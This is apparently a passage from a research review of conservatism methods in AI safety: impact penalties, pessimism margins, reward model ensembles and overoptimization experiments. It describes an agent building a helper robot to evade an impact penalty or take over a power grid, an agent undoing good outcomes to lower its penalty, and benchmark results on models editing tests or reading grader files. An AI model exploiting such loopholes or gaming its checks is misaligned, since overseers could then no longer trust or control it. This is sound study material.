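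More reach can also help, since the agent may find better ways to do what the designers wanted. If it learned to fix the software so well that the plan's utility rose to 0.9, the plan would be worth 0.8 and beat the takeover through the contractor. Which effect comes first depends on whether the agent's new abilities improve ordinary work faster than they reduce the measured impact of catastrophes.

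Donald Hobson, commenting on the post, objected that an agent might find a plan with enormous impact and even greater utility. He would have preferred a hard cap on impact. TurnTrout replied that utility is limited to 1. At λ = 0.1, a plan with an impact above 10 therefore always scores lower than doing nothing, so the penalty already caps impact at 1/λ. A separate cap would block the takeover through the contractor if the designers set it below 3. Neither kind of limit helps if the measured impact of a catastrophe is close to zero.

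### Building something else to do the work

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong describes how an agent could bring this about. In his example, a robot in a grid world earns its reward by reaching a blue button. The auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, and the penalty depends on how much each action changes the robot's ability to do so, compared with doing nothing that turn.

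1. The robot assembles a second robot from parts lying beside it. This doesn't move it any nearer to the red button or further from it, so it pays no penalty.
2. It programs the second robot to do nothing for two turns and then to do whatever the first robot would want. The first robot could still walk to the red button in the same number of turns, so it again pays nothing.
3. It switches the second robot on and does nothing from then on. Its action is now always the same as inaction, so the penalty is zero whatever the second robot does.

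A larger λ doesn't help, because the penalty it multiplies is zero. Comparing outcomes several steps ahead doesn't close the loophole either, because such penalties have to assume some policy that the first robot will follow during those steps. The first robot can program the second to preserve the first robot's abilities as long as the first robot follows that policy, and to act freely as soon as the first robot does anything else.

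Armstrong made a similar objection to Turner's repaired penalty, and Turner credits this version of it to a commenter named Ofer. Suppose the agent can build a powerful helper in N turns. If the agent finishes on time, the helper holds it back for one turn and then maximizes the proxy reward. If the agent pauses once and finishes a turn late, the helper starts maximizing immediately. At every turn, building and pausing therefore lead to the same total reward, so the penalty, which applies only when an action does better than pausing, stays at zero.

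The helper is one example of a more general loophole. AUP measures what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower its measured impact by restricting its own future actions. In Armstrong's grid world, a robot can jam its own steering and then walk straight past the red button without a penalty, because it can no longer turn to press it.

Turner broadly agreed with this diagnosis but was optimistic about a repair. Other objections that people thought would doom AUP had turned out to concern fixable design choices, and this one concerns how the agent measures inaction. Turner granted that because the objection had survived all four repairs, there was some evidence, though not strong evidence, that it is harder to fix. But it looks like fairly good evidence, because all four repairs kept the comparison between acting and pausing that the helper exploits.

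One could instead compare the agent's abilities with those it would have had if it had never acted. Armstrong finds that this restores part of the protection. The agent then can't use a helper to get around a penalty on becoming weaker, but it can still use one to become stronger than a penalty on gains would otherwise allow. In the grid-world tests, however, comparing against never having acted made two of the agents put the vase back on the conveyor belt.

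It is uncertain how easily a real agent could do this. Armstrong acknowledges that more auxiliary goals mean more constraints, since the helper must keep the agent's ability to achieve each one roughly unchanged. But he points out that a person found these strategies, and that an intelligent agent would have many more actions to choose from. The helper also only has to make the penalty smaller than it would be if the agent did the work directly.

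A weak agent can't build a helper, so tests on weak agents will never reveal the loophole. In the grid worlds used to test AUP, the agent could only move in four directions or stand still. Passing every test there with λ = 0.67 doesn't show what an agent would do with a box of parts or, in the coding agent's case, the ability to launch another program.

### When better foresight makes everything look dangerous

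Better foresight can also make an agent with a fixed λ too cautious. Suppose the designers of the research assistant list facts about the world and subtract 0.1 points for each one that it expects an action to change. Publishing a report earns 0.6 points. A simple model predicts that the report will change three of the facts, so publishing has a value of 0.3. A better model also predicts how readers will react and what they will do next, which raises the number of changed facts to eight. The value falls to −0.2, so the assistant doesn't publish the report, even though its actual consequences would be the same as before.

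Methods that penalize changes in the state of the world are the most affected when an agent can foresee more. Turner and colleagues describe Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* as minimizing change to features of the state. Relative reachability is less direct because it penalizes only the loss of reachable states, but in a world as complex as ours, almost any act makes some exact future state unreachable. A person who takes a different route to work may change who meets whom, and eventually who is born. An agent that could predict all this would find no low-impact option, even doing nothing.

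Designers could tell the agent to ignore effects that are hard to predict, but it would then have a reason to cause harm in unpredictable ways. They could also limit how well the agent models the consequences of its actions, but this would make it less useful.

An agent that has to act may try to cancel its effects instead. Relative reachability compares the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. Suppose an agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the agent, the vase would have fallen off and broken, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. It collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to be destroyed. Turner and colleagues note that relative reachability avoids this behavior if later states count as much as earlier ones. Still, the incentive is general, and an agent that foresees more of its effects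 has more of them to undo. A medical agent with such a penalty might cure a patient, predict everything the patient would go on to do, and then reverse the cure to minimize its penalty.

AUP avoids part of this problem because it measures changes in the agent's abilities. If the agent somehow rearranged distant stars that it could never reach, the state of the world would change enormously, but the agent's abilities would hardly change. AUP also compares each step with inaction at that step, which removes the reason to put the vase back. Turner once predicted that AUP would be less reliable for weak agents, because they don't understand how their abilities to achieve different goals are connected, and that it would become fully robust before human-level intelligence. The one-step and nine-step agents fit the prediction about weak agents, but Armstrong's helper is a reason to doubt that AUP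 would become fully robust.

The protection also depends on the auxiliary goals. A random goal defined on a very detailed description of the world might reward particular positions of air molecules, so the agent's ability to achieve it would vary for reasons nobody cares about.

Experiments in a larger environment give some idea how close a working λ is to one that paralyses the agent. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved AUP from grid worlds with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells, but its reward ignores the fragile green patterns it comes across. The researchers counted damage to these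 patterns as side effects.

The penalty used a single auxiliary goal, derived from a neural network that learned to compress what the agent saw while moving at random. The penalty's weight, λ, rose gradually to 0.1 during training. The agent earned 98% of the reward of an agent trained without the penalty and caused just over half the side effects. In a task where new cells kept appearing at random, it earned 111% of the other agent's reward with 39% of the side effects, but in another task it reduced side effects by only a quarter.

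For comparison, the researchers trained an agent penalized for every cell that differed from its starting value. In the three tasks where little else changed, this agent caused few side effects, and in two of them it caused fewer than AUP did. Where new cells kept appearing, it wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. Penalizing change from the starting state may therefore work well in a static environment but fail in one that changes on its own.

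Turner and colleagues also varied the final value of λ. At 0.5 the agent became more conservative, and at 1, the next value they tried, and above, it stopped moving entirely. The threshold for stopping is therefore somewhere between five and ten times the λ that worked. Multiplying every penalty by some factor has the same effect as multiplying λ by it, so if a better model made the measured impact of ordinary actions ten times larger, an agent trained with λ = 0.1 would probably do nothing.

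The researchers suggest why the measured impact could rise. An agent may affect distant parts of the world in ways its learned attainable utilities don't reflect, and a better model would presumably register more of these effects. But they did not vary the quality of the model, so this is a prediction, and the size of any increase is unknown. Some of the paralysis may also come from training, since they warn that an agent has no time to adapt if λ is too high and chooses inaction to escape the penalty.

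Other settings also failed to carry over between environments. In the grid worlds, adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects without hurting performance. In SafeLife, one goal worked well, but four or eight did surprisingly badly, and the researchers could not explain why. The λ values from the two environments aren't comparable either, because the SafeLife version doesn't divide by the value of inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP from attainable utilities to other kinds of score and replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts while the system runs.

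A single improvement in the agent's model could give reasons both to lower λ and to raise it. Suppose that fixing the software still has a utility of 0.6, but the agent now foresees so many more consequences that the plan's measured impact rises from 1 to 8. At λ = 0.1, the plan is worth −0.2. The agent has also learned to build a helper that takes control of the grid, with a utility of 1 and a measured impact of 0.5, so that plan is worth 0.95. The company sees that the agent has become dangerous and raises λ to 1. The useful plan falls to −7.4, but the helper is still worth 0.5, so the agent builds it.

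## Can more search use up a fixed pessimism margin?

Unlike an impact weight, which guards against side effects, a pessimism margin guards against errors in the proxy reward. The company's half-point margin for replacing its standard answer works only if the reward model overrates the new answer by less than half a point. That becomes less likely as the assistant compares more answers, because the highest-scoring answer is often badly overrated.

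### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value is on average worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

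With N options of equal value, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by roughly σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. The formula is slightly too high for moderate N. For 1,000 options it gives 3.7σ, while the exact average is 3.2σ.

The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54, and if they are three apart, it falls to 0.07. These are Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected figures, published after a simulation error had made the originals too low (0.22 instead of 0.54 in the first case). More search is therefore most misleading when many options are about equally good, because the ranking then mostly reflects errors.

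*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that optimization can systematically exploit a model's errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

### How fast the margin must grow

Subtracting the same margin from every score does not change which answer the optimizer picks. If two answers score 2.0 and 1.7, subtracting 0.5 gives 1.5 and 1.2, so the first still ranks higher. A constant margin matters only when a new option must beat a safe default by that margin to replace it.

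Suppose the reward model's errors have a standard deviation σ of one sixth of a point, so the company's half-point margin is 3σ. The assistant compares N new answers, none of them better than the standard one. Each has a 0.135% chance of clearing the margin by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)^N. To keep this chance below a small δ, the company can calculate the margin m as follows.

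1. The chance that any of the N answers clears the margin is at most N times the chance that one does.
2. For Gaussian errors, the chance that one does is at most exp(−m²/(2σ²)).
3. Setting N · exp(−m²/(2σ²)) equal to δ gives m = σ√(2 ln(N/δ)).

The last column of the table gives the exact margins for independent errors. The formula gives slightly larger margins, such as 4.8σ for 1,000 answers.

| Answers compared | Average highest error | Chance that a worthless answer clears 3σ | Margin that keeps this chance at 1% |
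|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 1.3% | 3.1σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 13% | 3.7σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 74% | 4.3σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ | nearly 100% | 5.6σ |

A company that tested the 3σ margin with 10 answers per question would rarely see it fail, but with 1,000 answers it would fail on most questions. These failures do no harm if the new answers are as good as the standard one. But if every new answer is worse by σ, the chance that at least one clears the margin is 3% with 1,000 answers and 96% with 100,000.

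The required margin grows slowly with N, so adjusting it is practical for a company that knows N. Going from 1,000 answers to a million adds only 1.3σ. With best-of-n, N is the number of draws, but reinforcement learning has no such count. The slow growth also depends on light-tailed errors. If the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x³, the margin must be about 46 for 1,000 answers and 460 for a million.

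### Covering every option at once

The 3σ margin guarantees only that the reward model is unlikely to overrate a given answer by more than the margin, so an optimizer that compares enough answers will still find exceptions. A uniform bound is stronger because it guarantees, with 99% probability for example, that the reward model overrates no answer by more than that answer's margin.

Let u(a) be the margin for answer a, which can be larger for unfamiliar answers. If r̂(a) − u(a) never exceeds the true reward of a, and the agent leaves the default only when r̂(a) − u(a) exceeds the default's true reward, then any answer it switches to is better than the default. This holds no matter how many answers the agent compared or how it found them.

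It is hard to make such a bound tight enough to be useful. Applying the formula to all 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences gives a margin of 96σ, which almost no real improvement would exceed. Practical bounds assume that similar answers have similar errors, so checking some answers tells us about the rest.

Stronger search over the same answers can't make a uniform bound false, but adding new options can. If the company calculated its margins for one-page answers and then let the assistant write 100-page reports or publish web pages, the bound would not cover the new options. New kinds of questions could also make it false. If the 99% guarantee fails, search strength matters because a weak optimizer may miss the overrated answers that a strong one finds.

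Smith and Winkler instead recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. In the simplest case, this means moving each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, and moving noisier estimates further. If the true quality of answers and the reward model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the correct adjustment halves every estimate. The best of 1,000 answers then has an average adjusted estimate of 2.3, which is also its average true quality. The two averages are equal for any N.

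The adjustment works only if the prior assumption is right. If true quality actually has a standard deviation of 0.5, halving the estimates is not enough. The best of 10 answers is still overrated by 0.5 on average, and the best of 1,000 by 1.1.

### Margins based on disagreement

Designers rarely know how large a reward model's errors are, so they have to estimate them. One approach is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward. In some experiments, the researchers flipped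 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

The two pessimistic rules showed no overoptimization in best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, or about 8.4 nats. The plain average did overoptimize when the labels were noisy. Because the variance penalty used the same weight throughout, this is good evidence that a fixed setting can prevent overoptimization under much more search when the margin varies between answers.

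Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The pessimistic rules reduced it but eliminated it only when the researchers added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model and noisy labels, they needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance.

Coste and colleagues' results also suggest that errors may grow during optimization. When the policy maximized the plain average with noisy labels, the variance between the reward models rose about 2.5-fold. If the models' errors grow in step with their disagreement, a fixed margin that was 3σ at the start would be only 1.9σ by the end, and a worthless answer would be about 21 times as likely to clear it. When the policy was trained with the variance penalty, the variance rose by only about 20%.

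Disagreement among the reward models doesn't reveal errors they all share. If the raters rewarded citations without checking them, all five models might overrate an invented citation by about a point and differ by only 0.1. A variance penalty with a weight of 0.5 would then subtract 0.005 points.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found shared errors of this kind using real human ratings. They trained 25 reward models per task and size, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but two models from different pretraining runs picked different best-of-16 answers more than half the time. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members shared one. But policies trained on these ensembles still wrote summaries that were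 too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality, because all the reward models in the ensemble had similar errors that optimization could exploit.

The harder the policy optimizes, the larger the variance penalty has to be. Suppose a group of answers are equally good, but their scores have Gaussian errors with variance σ². Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the overrated answers gain more probability than the underrated ones lose, so the group's total probability rises as if every answer scored σ²/(2β) more. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives this bonus and a pessimistic counterpart, which subtracts σ²/(2β) from the average score.

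If σ is 1, the bonus is 0.5 points at β = 1 and 2 points at β = 0.25. A variance penalty with a fixed weight of 0.5 cancels the bonus at β = 1 but only a quarter of it at β = 0.25, so a designer who lowers β to get more optimization must also raise the weight. In purely theoretical work, Hahami and colleagues stress that the correction depends on how accurately σ is estimated. They put the typical error in the estimated variance at about 71% with five reward models.

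### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Designers can also build the margin into the reward model itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a second round of reward model training. This round repeatedly finds the answers that best-of-n would select and lowers their scores relative to those of a reference policy, while still requiring the reward model to predict the human preferences in the data. Scores therefore fall most where the data constrain them least.

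They tested the method on summaries written by a one-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the share of its summaries that a larger language model preferred to human-written ones, after reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Divergence | Without KL penalty | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 nats | 7.2% | 192.6 nats |
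| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 nats | 40.8% | 114.0 nats |

Xu and colleagues conclude that KL regularization is unnecessary with a pessimistic reward model. In their experiment, a policy moved more than 100 nats from its reference without a collapse in quality. This is a demanding test because they set n to 64 in the second round of training, and best-of-64 moves a policy only about 3.2 nats from its reference. But the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did almost as well, and the experiment covers only one small model and one judge.

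They also ran best-of-n with 16, 32, 64 and 128 draws. The pessimistic reward model's win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.2%, compared with 28.4% to 34.2% for the ordinary one. But they changed n in the second round of training too, so the results don't show whether a reward model trained against 16 draws would hold up against 128.

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the resulting best-of-n policy can be than any other best-of-n policy that the data cover well. The bound allows for every reward model in the class they consider, but assumes that the class contains the true reward. It covers best-of-n only with the same n as in training, so it doesn't apply to their reinforcement learning result. The bound is also loose. If rewards range from −5 to 5, the company would need more than 8 million comparisons before the bound ruled out even the worst possible outcome.

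### Raising the number of draws

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested this more directly in *From Curiosity to Caution* by increasing the number of draws to 512 while keeping the reward model and the penalty fixed. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers to grade-school maths problems. When the network's error is large, the answer is probably unlike those it was trained on, so they subtracted a penalty proportional to the error. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of draws and at 512.

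| Test | Reward model only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mostly not maths) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty almost stopped the decline on problems like those the network had learned from. In one example, it moved a long but wrong answer from first to 996th in the reward model's ranking of 1,000 answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty prevented only part of the decline, and ignoring the reward model worked better. This fits the earlier point that a bound that holds under more search can still fail in new situations.

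The penalty's weight mattered more as the number of draws grew. On GSM8K, a weight of 0.2 was only 2.6 percentage points behind a weight of 0.8 when each used its best number of draws, but 8.5 points behind at 512 draws. Designers who tuned the weight with few draws could easily have set it too low. Yu and colleagues also prove, in a simplified linear setting, that the penalty's advantage over ordinary best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √(ln N).

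Improving the network that measures uncertainty can reduce accuracy. Larger networks reproduced the reward model's representations more closely, but at the largest number of draws their accuracy was 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for smaller networks. Yu and colleagues explain that the larger networks also reproduced the representations of unusual answers. The penalty for those answers would then shrink even if its weight stayed the same.

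### Deferring to a mentor

All of these methods estimate the reward of an answer. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply pessimism to the agent's model of the whole world. Their agent can also ask a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, to choose an action for it. (Cohen and colleagues later used a similar kind of pessimism for imitating people.)

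1. The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible world-models and updates these probabilities as it observes the world.
2. It takes the most probable models until together they cover a fraction b of its belief, such as 95%. This fraction is the conservatism setting.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these models.
4. It estimates how well the mentor would do by drawing one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. If that estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount, or if its worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

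Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Their safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as the agent destroying the electricity grid. For any such event, every world-model has a twin that is identical until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after. Nothing the agent observes beforehand can distinguish the true world from its twin. If b is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers, and any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor.

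The probability that the agent ever causes the event through an action the mentor didn't choose is at most (1 − b)/w, where w is the probability the agent initially assigned to the twin. If w is 0.001 and b is 99.999%, the risk is at most 1% over the agent's whole lifetime. The designers don't have to describe the event or even know about it. The agent in the proof already plans perfectly, so a stronger search can't break the guarantee.

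The guarantee holds only if the agent's set of world-models contains the true world and checking whether the event has happened doesn't take too much computation. It also applies only to the step at which the event first occurs. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor flips a fair coin and heads earns more than tails. At any setting below 100%, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, and an observer eventually becomes 99% sure that the choices aren't random. A high b makes it unlikely that the agent takes the step that first makes the observer 99% sure, but one of the mentor's flips can be that step.

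Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm except for very simple sets of world-models, so nobody can yet run such an agent on a realistic problem. Their formula does suggest that the guarantee from a fixed b could weaken as the agent considers more kinds of world. The agent would have to spread its initial belief over more models, which may leave less for any particular twin. If w fell from 0.001 to 0.00001, the bound at b = 99.999% would rise from 1% to 100%, and the designers would have to raise b to 99.99999% to bring the bound back to 1%. Letting the mentor act for a while first would concentrate the agent's belief on models that fit the evidence, but the twin's probability relative to the true world would stay as the designers' prior set it, because both fit that evidence equally well.

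## What have experiments found when optimization gets stronger?

Most experiments on overoptimization follow one optimizer as it moves further from its base policy, which amounts to loosening the conservatism setting. Testing whether a fixed setting stays safe would require improving the optimizer while holding the setting constant. Few researchers have done this, and the experiments that come closest have produced mixed results.

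### Moving further from the base policy

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers and, in each pair, labeled the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, whose average gold reward they set to zero. The gold reward R then followed two formulas:

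- best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a measures how fast the true reward rises at first, and b measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing runs with up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000 draws.

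Under the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Under the second, it returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. A divergence budget several times too large can therefore cancel the whole benefit of training.

The location of the peak depends on the reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller b. Suppose a is 1 for two reward models, while b is 0.5 for the smaller one and 0.25 for the larger. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1 nat for the smaller model and at 4 nats for the larger, so the best budget for the larger model would leave no gain with the smaller one. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Aouad and colleagues' rule likewise ties the KL budget to the number of comparisons.

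Size is a less reliable guide to how well reward models resist exploitation when the models come from different developers. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good answer and one that exploits a known weakness. The models scored the good answer higher 68% to 84% of the time, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones. When the bad answer left out statements of uncertainty, one 3-billion-parameter model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time.

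A reward model's accuracy on ordinary data may not reliably predict how well it withstands optimization either. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss (error on data held back from training) withstand optimization equally well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), however, describes newer work on reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring an answer. These models did better on validation tests, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, once a policy optimized against them.

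### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues used a KL penalty in only one set of their reinforcement learning runs, in which they varied its coefficient β. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not change the gold reward. It made the policy stop moving earlier, much as ending training early would. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to training details.

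Most of Gao and colleagues' runs had no KL constraint. Their curves show what happens as the divergence grows, so they are better evidence that a loose limit is dangerous than that a strict one fails. Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that severe overoptimization routinely occurs even under strict KL constraints.

Reinforcement learning uses more divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so its gold reward rose more slowly per nat and started to fall later. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. This suggests that the damage depends more on how much proxy reward the optimizer has gained than on how far the policy has moved. If so, a divergence budget that is safe for an optimizer that gains little proxy reward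 per nat could be too loose for one that gains more.

They also estimated the benefit of replacing the reward model during training. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, covering the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, increases the gold reward by b·d·ln k. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage, which they did not test.

### Making the agent more capable

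Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the agent's capability instead of its distance from a base policy. They tested nine flawed proxies across the Atari game Riverraid and traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators like those Laidlaw and colleagues later used. The agents had no KL limit, so the experiments show the effect of capability without that constraint.

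They made the agents more capable in four ways.

| Improvement | Where they tested it | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | all four environments | usually rose | fell for five of the nine proxies |
| Longer training | Riverraid | rose | rose, then fell |
| Finer control of acceleration | traffic | roughly constant | fell |
| More testing for infections | pandemic | roughly constant | fell slightly |

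A larger network or longer training mainly strengthens the search, while finer control and better information expand what the agent can do. In Riverraid, with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training lowered the true reward but larger networks did not. A designer who tested only larger networks would have thought this proxy safe.

For four of the five proxies that failed, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars merging onto a highway, and the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks merged, slowing the other cars slightly, but agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because there were far more cars on the highway than on the ramp, but the stopped cars never reached their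 destinations.

The other failures are less clear-cut. In the pandemic simulator, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because early restrictions may be unpopular, a factor the proxy left out. In the diabetes simulator, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure because the true reward was the cost of treatment. Many patients would prefer the larger network's treatment. In Riverraid, a proxy that rewarded surviving without shooting also led to higher game scores as networks grew, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane from moving.

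Abrupt drops make it hard to loosen a setting gradually and stop at the first sign of trouble, so Pan and colleagues tested whether a policy's distance from a trusted one could reveal the failures. They trained policies of many sizes, labelled each as acceptable or problematic, and measured how much its choices of action differed from those of a small policy known to behave acceptably. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. Average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures distance much as a KL limit on actions does, scored 89% on one traffic task and 45% on the pandemic task. Each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60% on at least one task.

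### The same penalty on larger models

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, came closer to testing a fixed setting. They trained models of three sizes with the same seven values of β, using methods that train the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model.

The best-known of these methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), is derived from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. It treats β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the policy's implied reward for answer y, and adjusts the policy until the implied rewards match the raters' choices. If raters prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, the gap in reward is 1 point. To match that gap, the two answers' values of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must differ by 2 when β = 0.5 and by 10 when β = 0.1, so the policy has to move much further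 from its base when β is smaller.

The models had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and learned to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. As the divergence grew, the share of the models' summaries that GPT-4 preferred rose and then fell, a pattern that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted well. With a looser setting, models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data and got worse with further training.

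At the same β, the smallest model moved much further from its base model than the larger ones did and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with IPO, one of the three training methods. In this experiment, the same β was safer for larger models.

That result is encouraging but covers only part of the question. Larger models are better base models, so the experiment changes the reference point as well as the optimizer. Gao and colleagues found that policy size had little effect on overoptimization. The methods also learn from a fixed set of comparisons and never submit new answers to a proxy during training, so a stronger optimizer has fewer chances to find answers that the proxy overrates.

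Rafailov and colleagues also found that an answer's length explained much more of the variation in its log density ratio for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. Length also explained more under tighter KL budgets at every model size. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to change, learns the simplest pattern in the data. A tight budget can therefore keep a policy close to its base while making its remaining changes less useful. Adding a correction for length did not prevent overoptimization, and it did worse than ordinary training at low divergence.

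### An alternative to the KL penalty

A KL penalty keeps the policy near its base because the proxy is more accurate there. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tried to steer the policy towards places where the proxy is accurate, however far from the base they are. They argue that true quality seldom changes sharply between similar answers, so a narrow peak in the proxy reward is probably an error.

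Their method penalizes the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the proxy reward changes as the policy's parameters change.

1. Compute the gradient of the proxy reward as usual.
2. Move the parameters a small distance along it and compute the gradient again.
3. Use the difference between the two to push the policy towards flatter regions.

They compared this with a KL penalty in several tasks, and the table gives the results for two. In the first, a language model compared the policy's answers with reference answers. In the second, policies learned grade-school maths from the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, and the table gives their real accuracy.

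| Training | Answers preferred, 0.5B | Answers preferred, 1.5B | Answers preferred, 3B | Maths, 0.5B | Maths, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No limit | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

In one maths result, a more capable policy did worse when optimized against the same proxy. Without a limit, the smaller policy improved, while the larger one's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. A KL penalty prevented this collapse. Ackermann and colleagues found that policies fooled the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Only the smaller policy's results are averaged over several runs, so the size of the larger one's collapse is uncertain.

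For the comparisons with reference answers, Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each penalty separately for each model size. Their results show that a KL penalty helps at each size when β is retuned, but not that one value of β works at every size. The gradient penalty's strength also has to be chosen, and the penalty can fail if the proxy is wrong over a broad, flat region. A reward model that gives high scores to every convincing citation might be wrong in this way.

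They also found that β alone doesn't determine where training ends. In theory, training for i rounds at β and resetting the reference policy between rounds has the same best policy as one round at β/i. In practice, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with resets beat the reference summaries 78% of the time, compared with 62% under a fixed reference, and no smaller β with the fixed reference reached 78%. A company that improves its training method could therefore get a different policy from the same β, even if the theoretical best policy hasn't changed.

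### Hacking rates in newer models

Commercial models have become much more capable in a few years. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models cheated on tasks that they could solve honestly or through a shortcut, such as editing the test or reading the answers from a file meant for the grader. The hard version of each task offered the same shortcuts as the standard version but took more work to solve honestly. The table shows seven of the models.

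| Model | Tasks solved | Runs with an exploit, standard | Runs with an exploit, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
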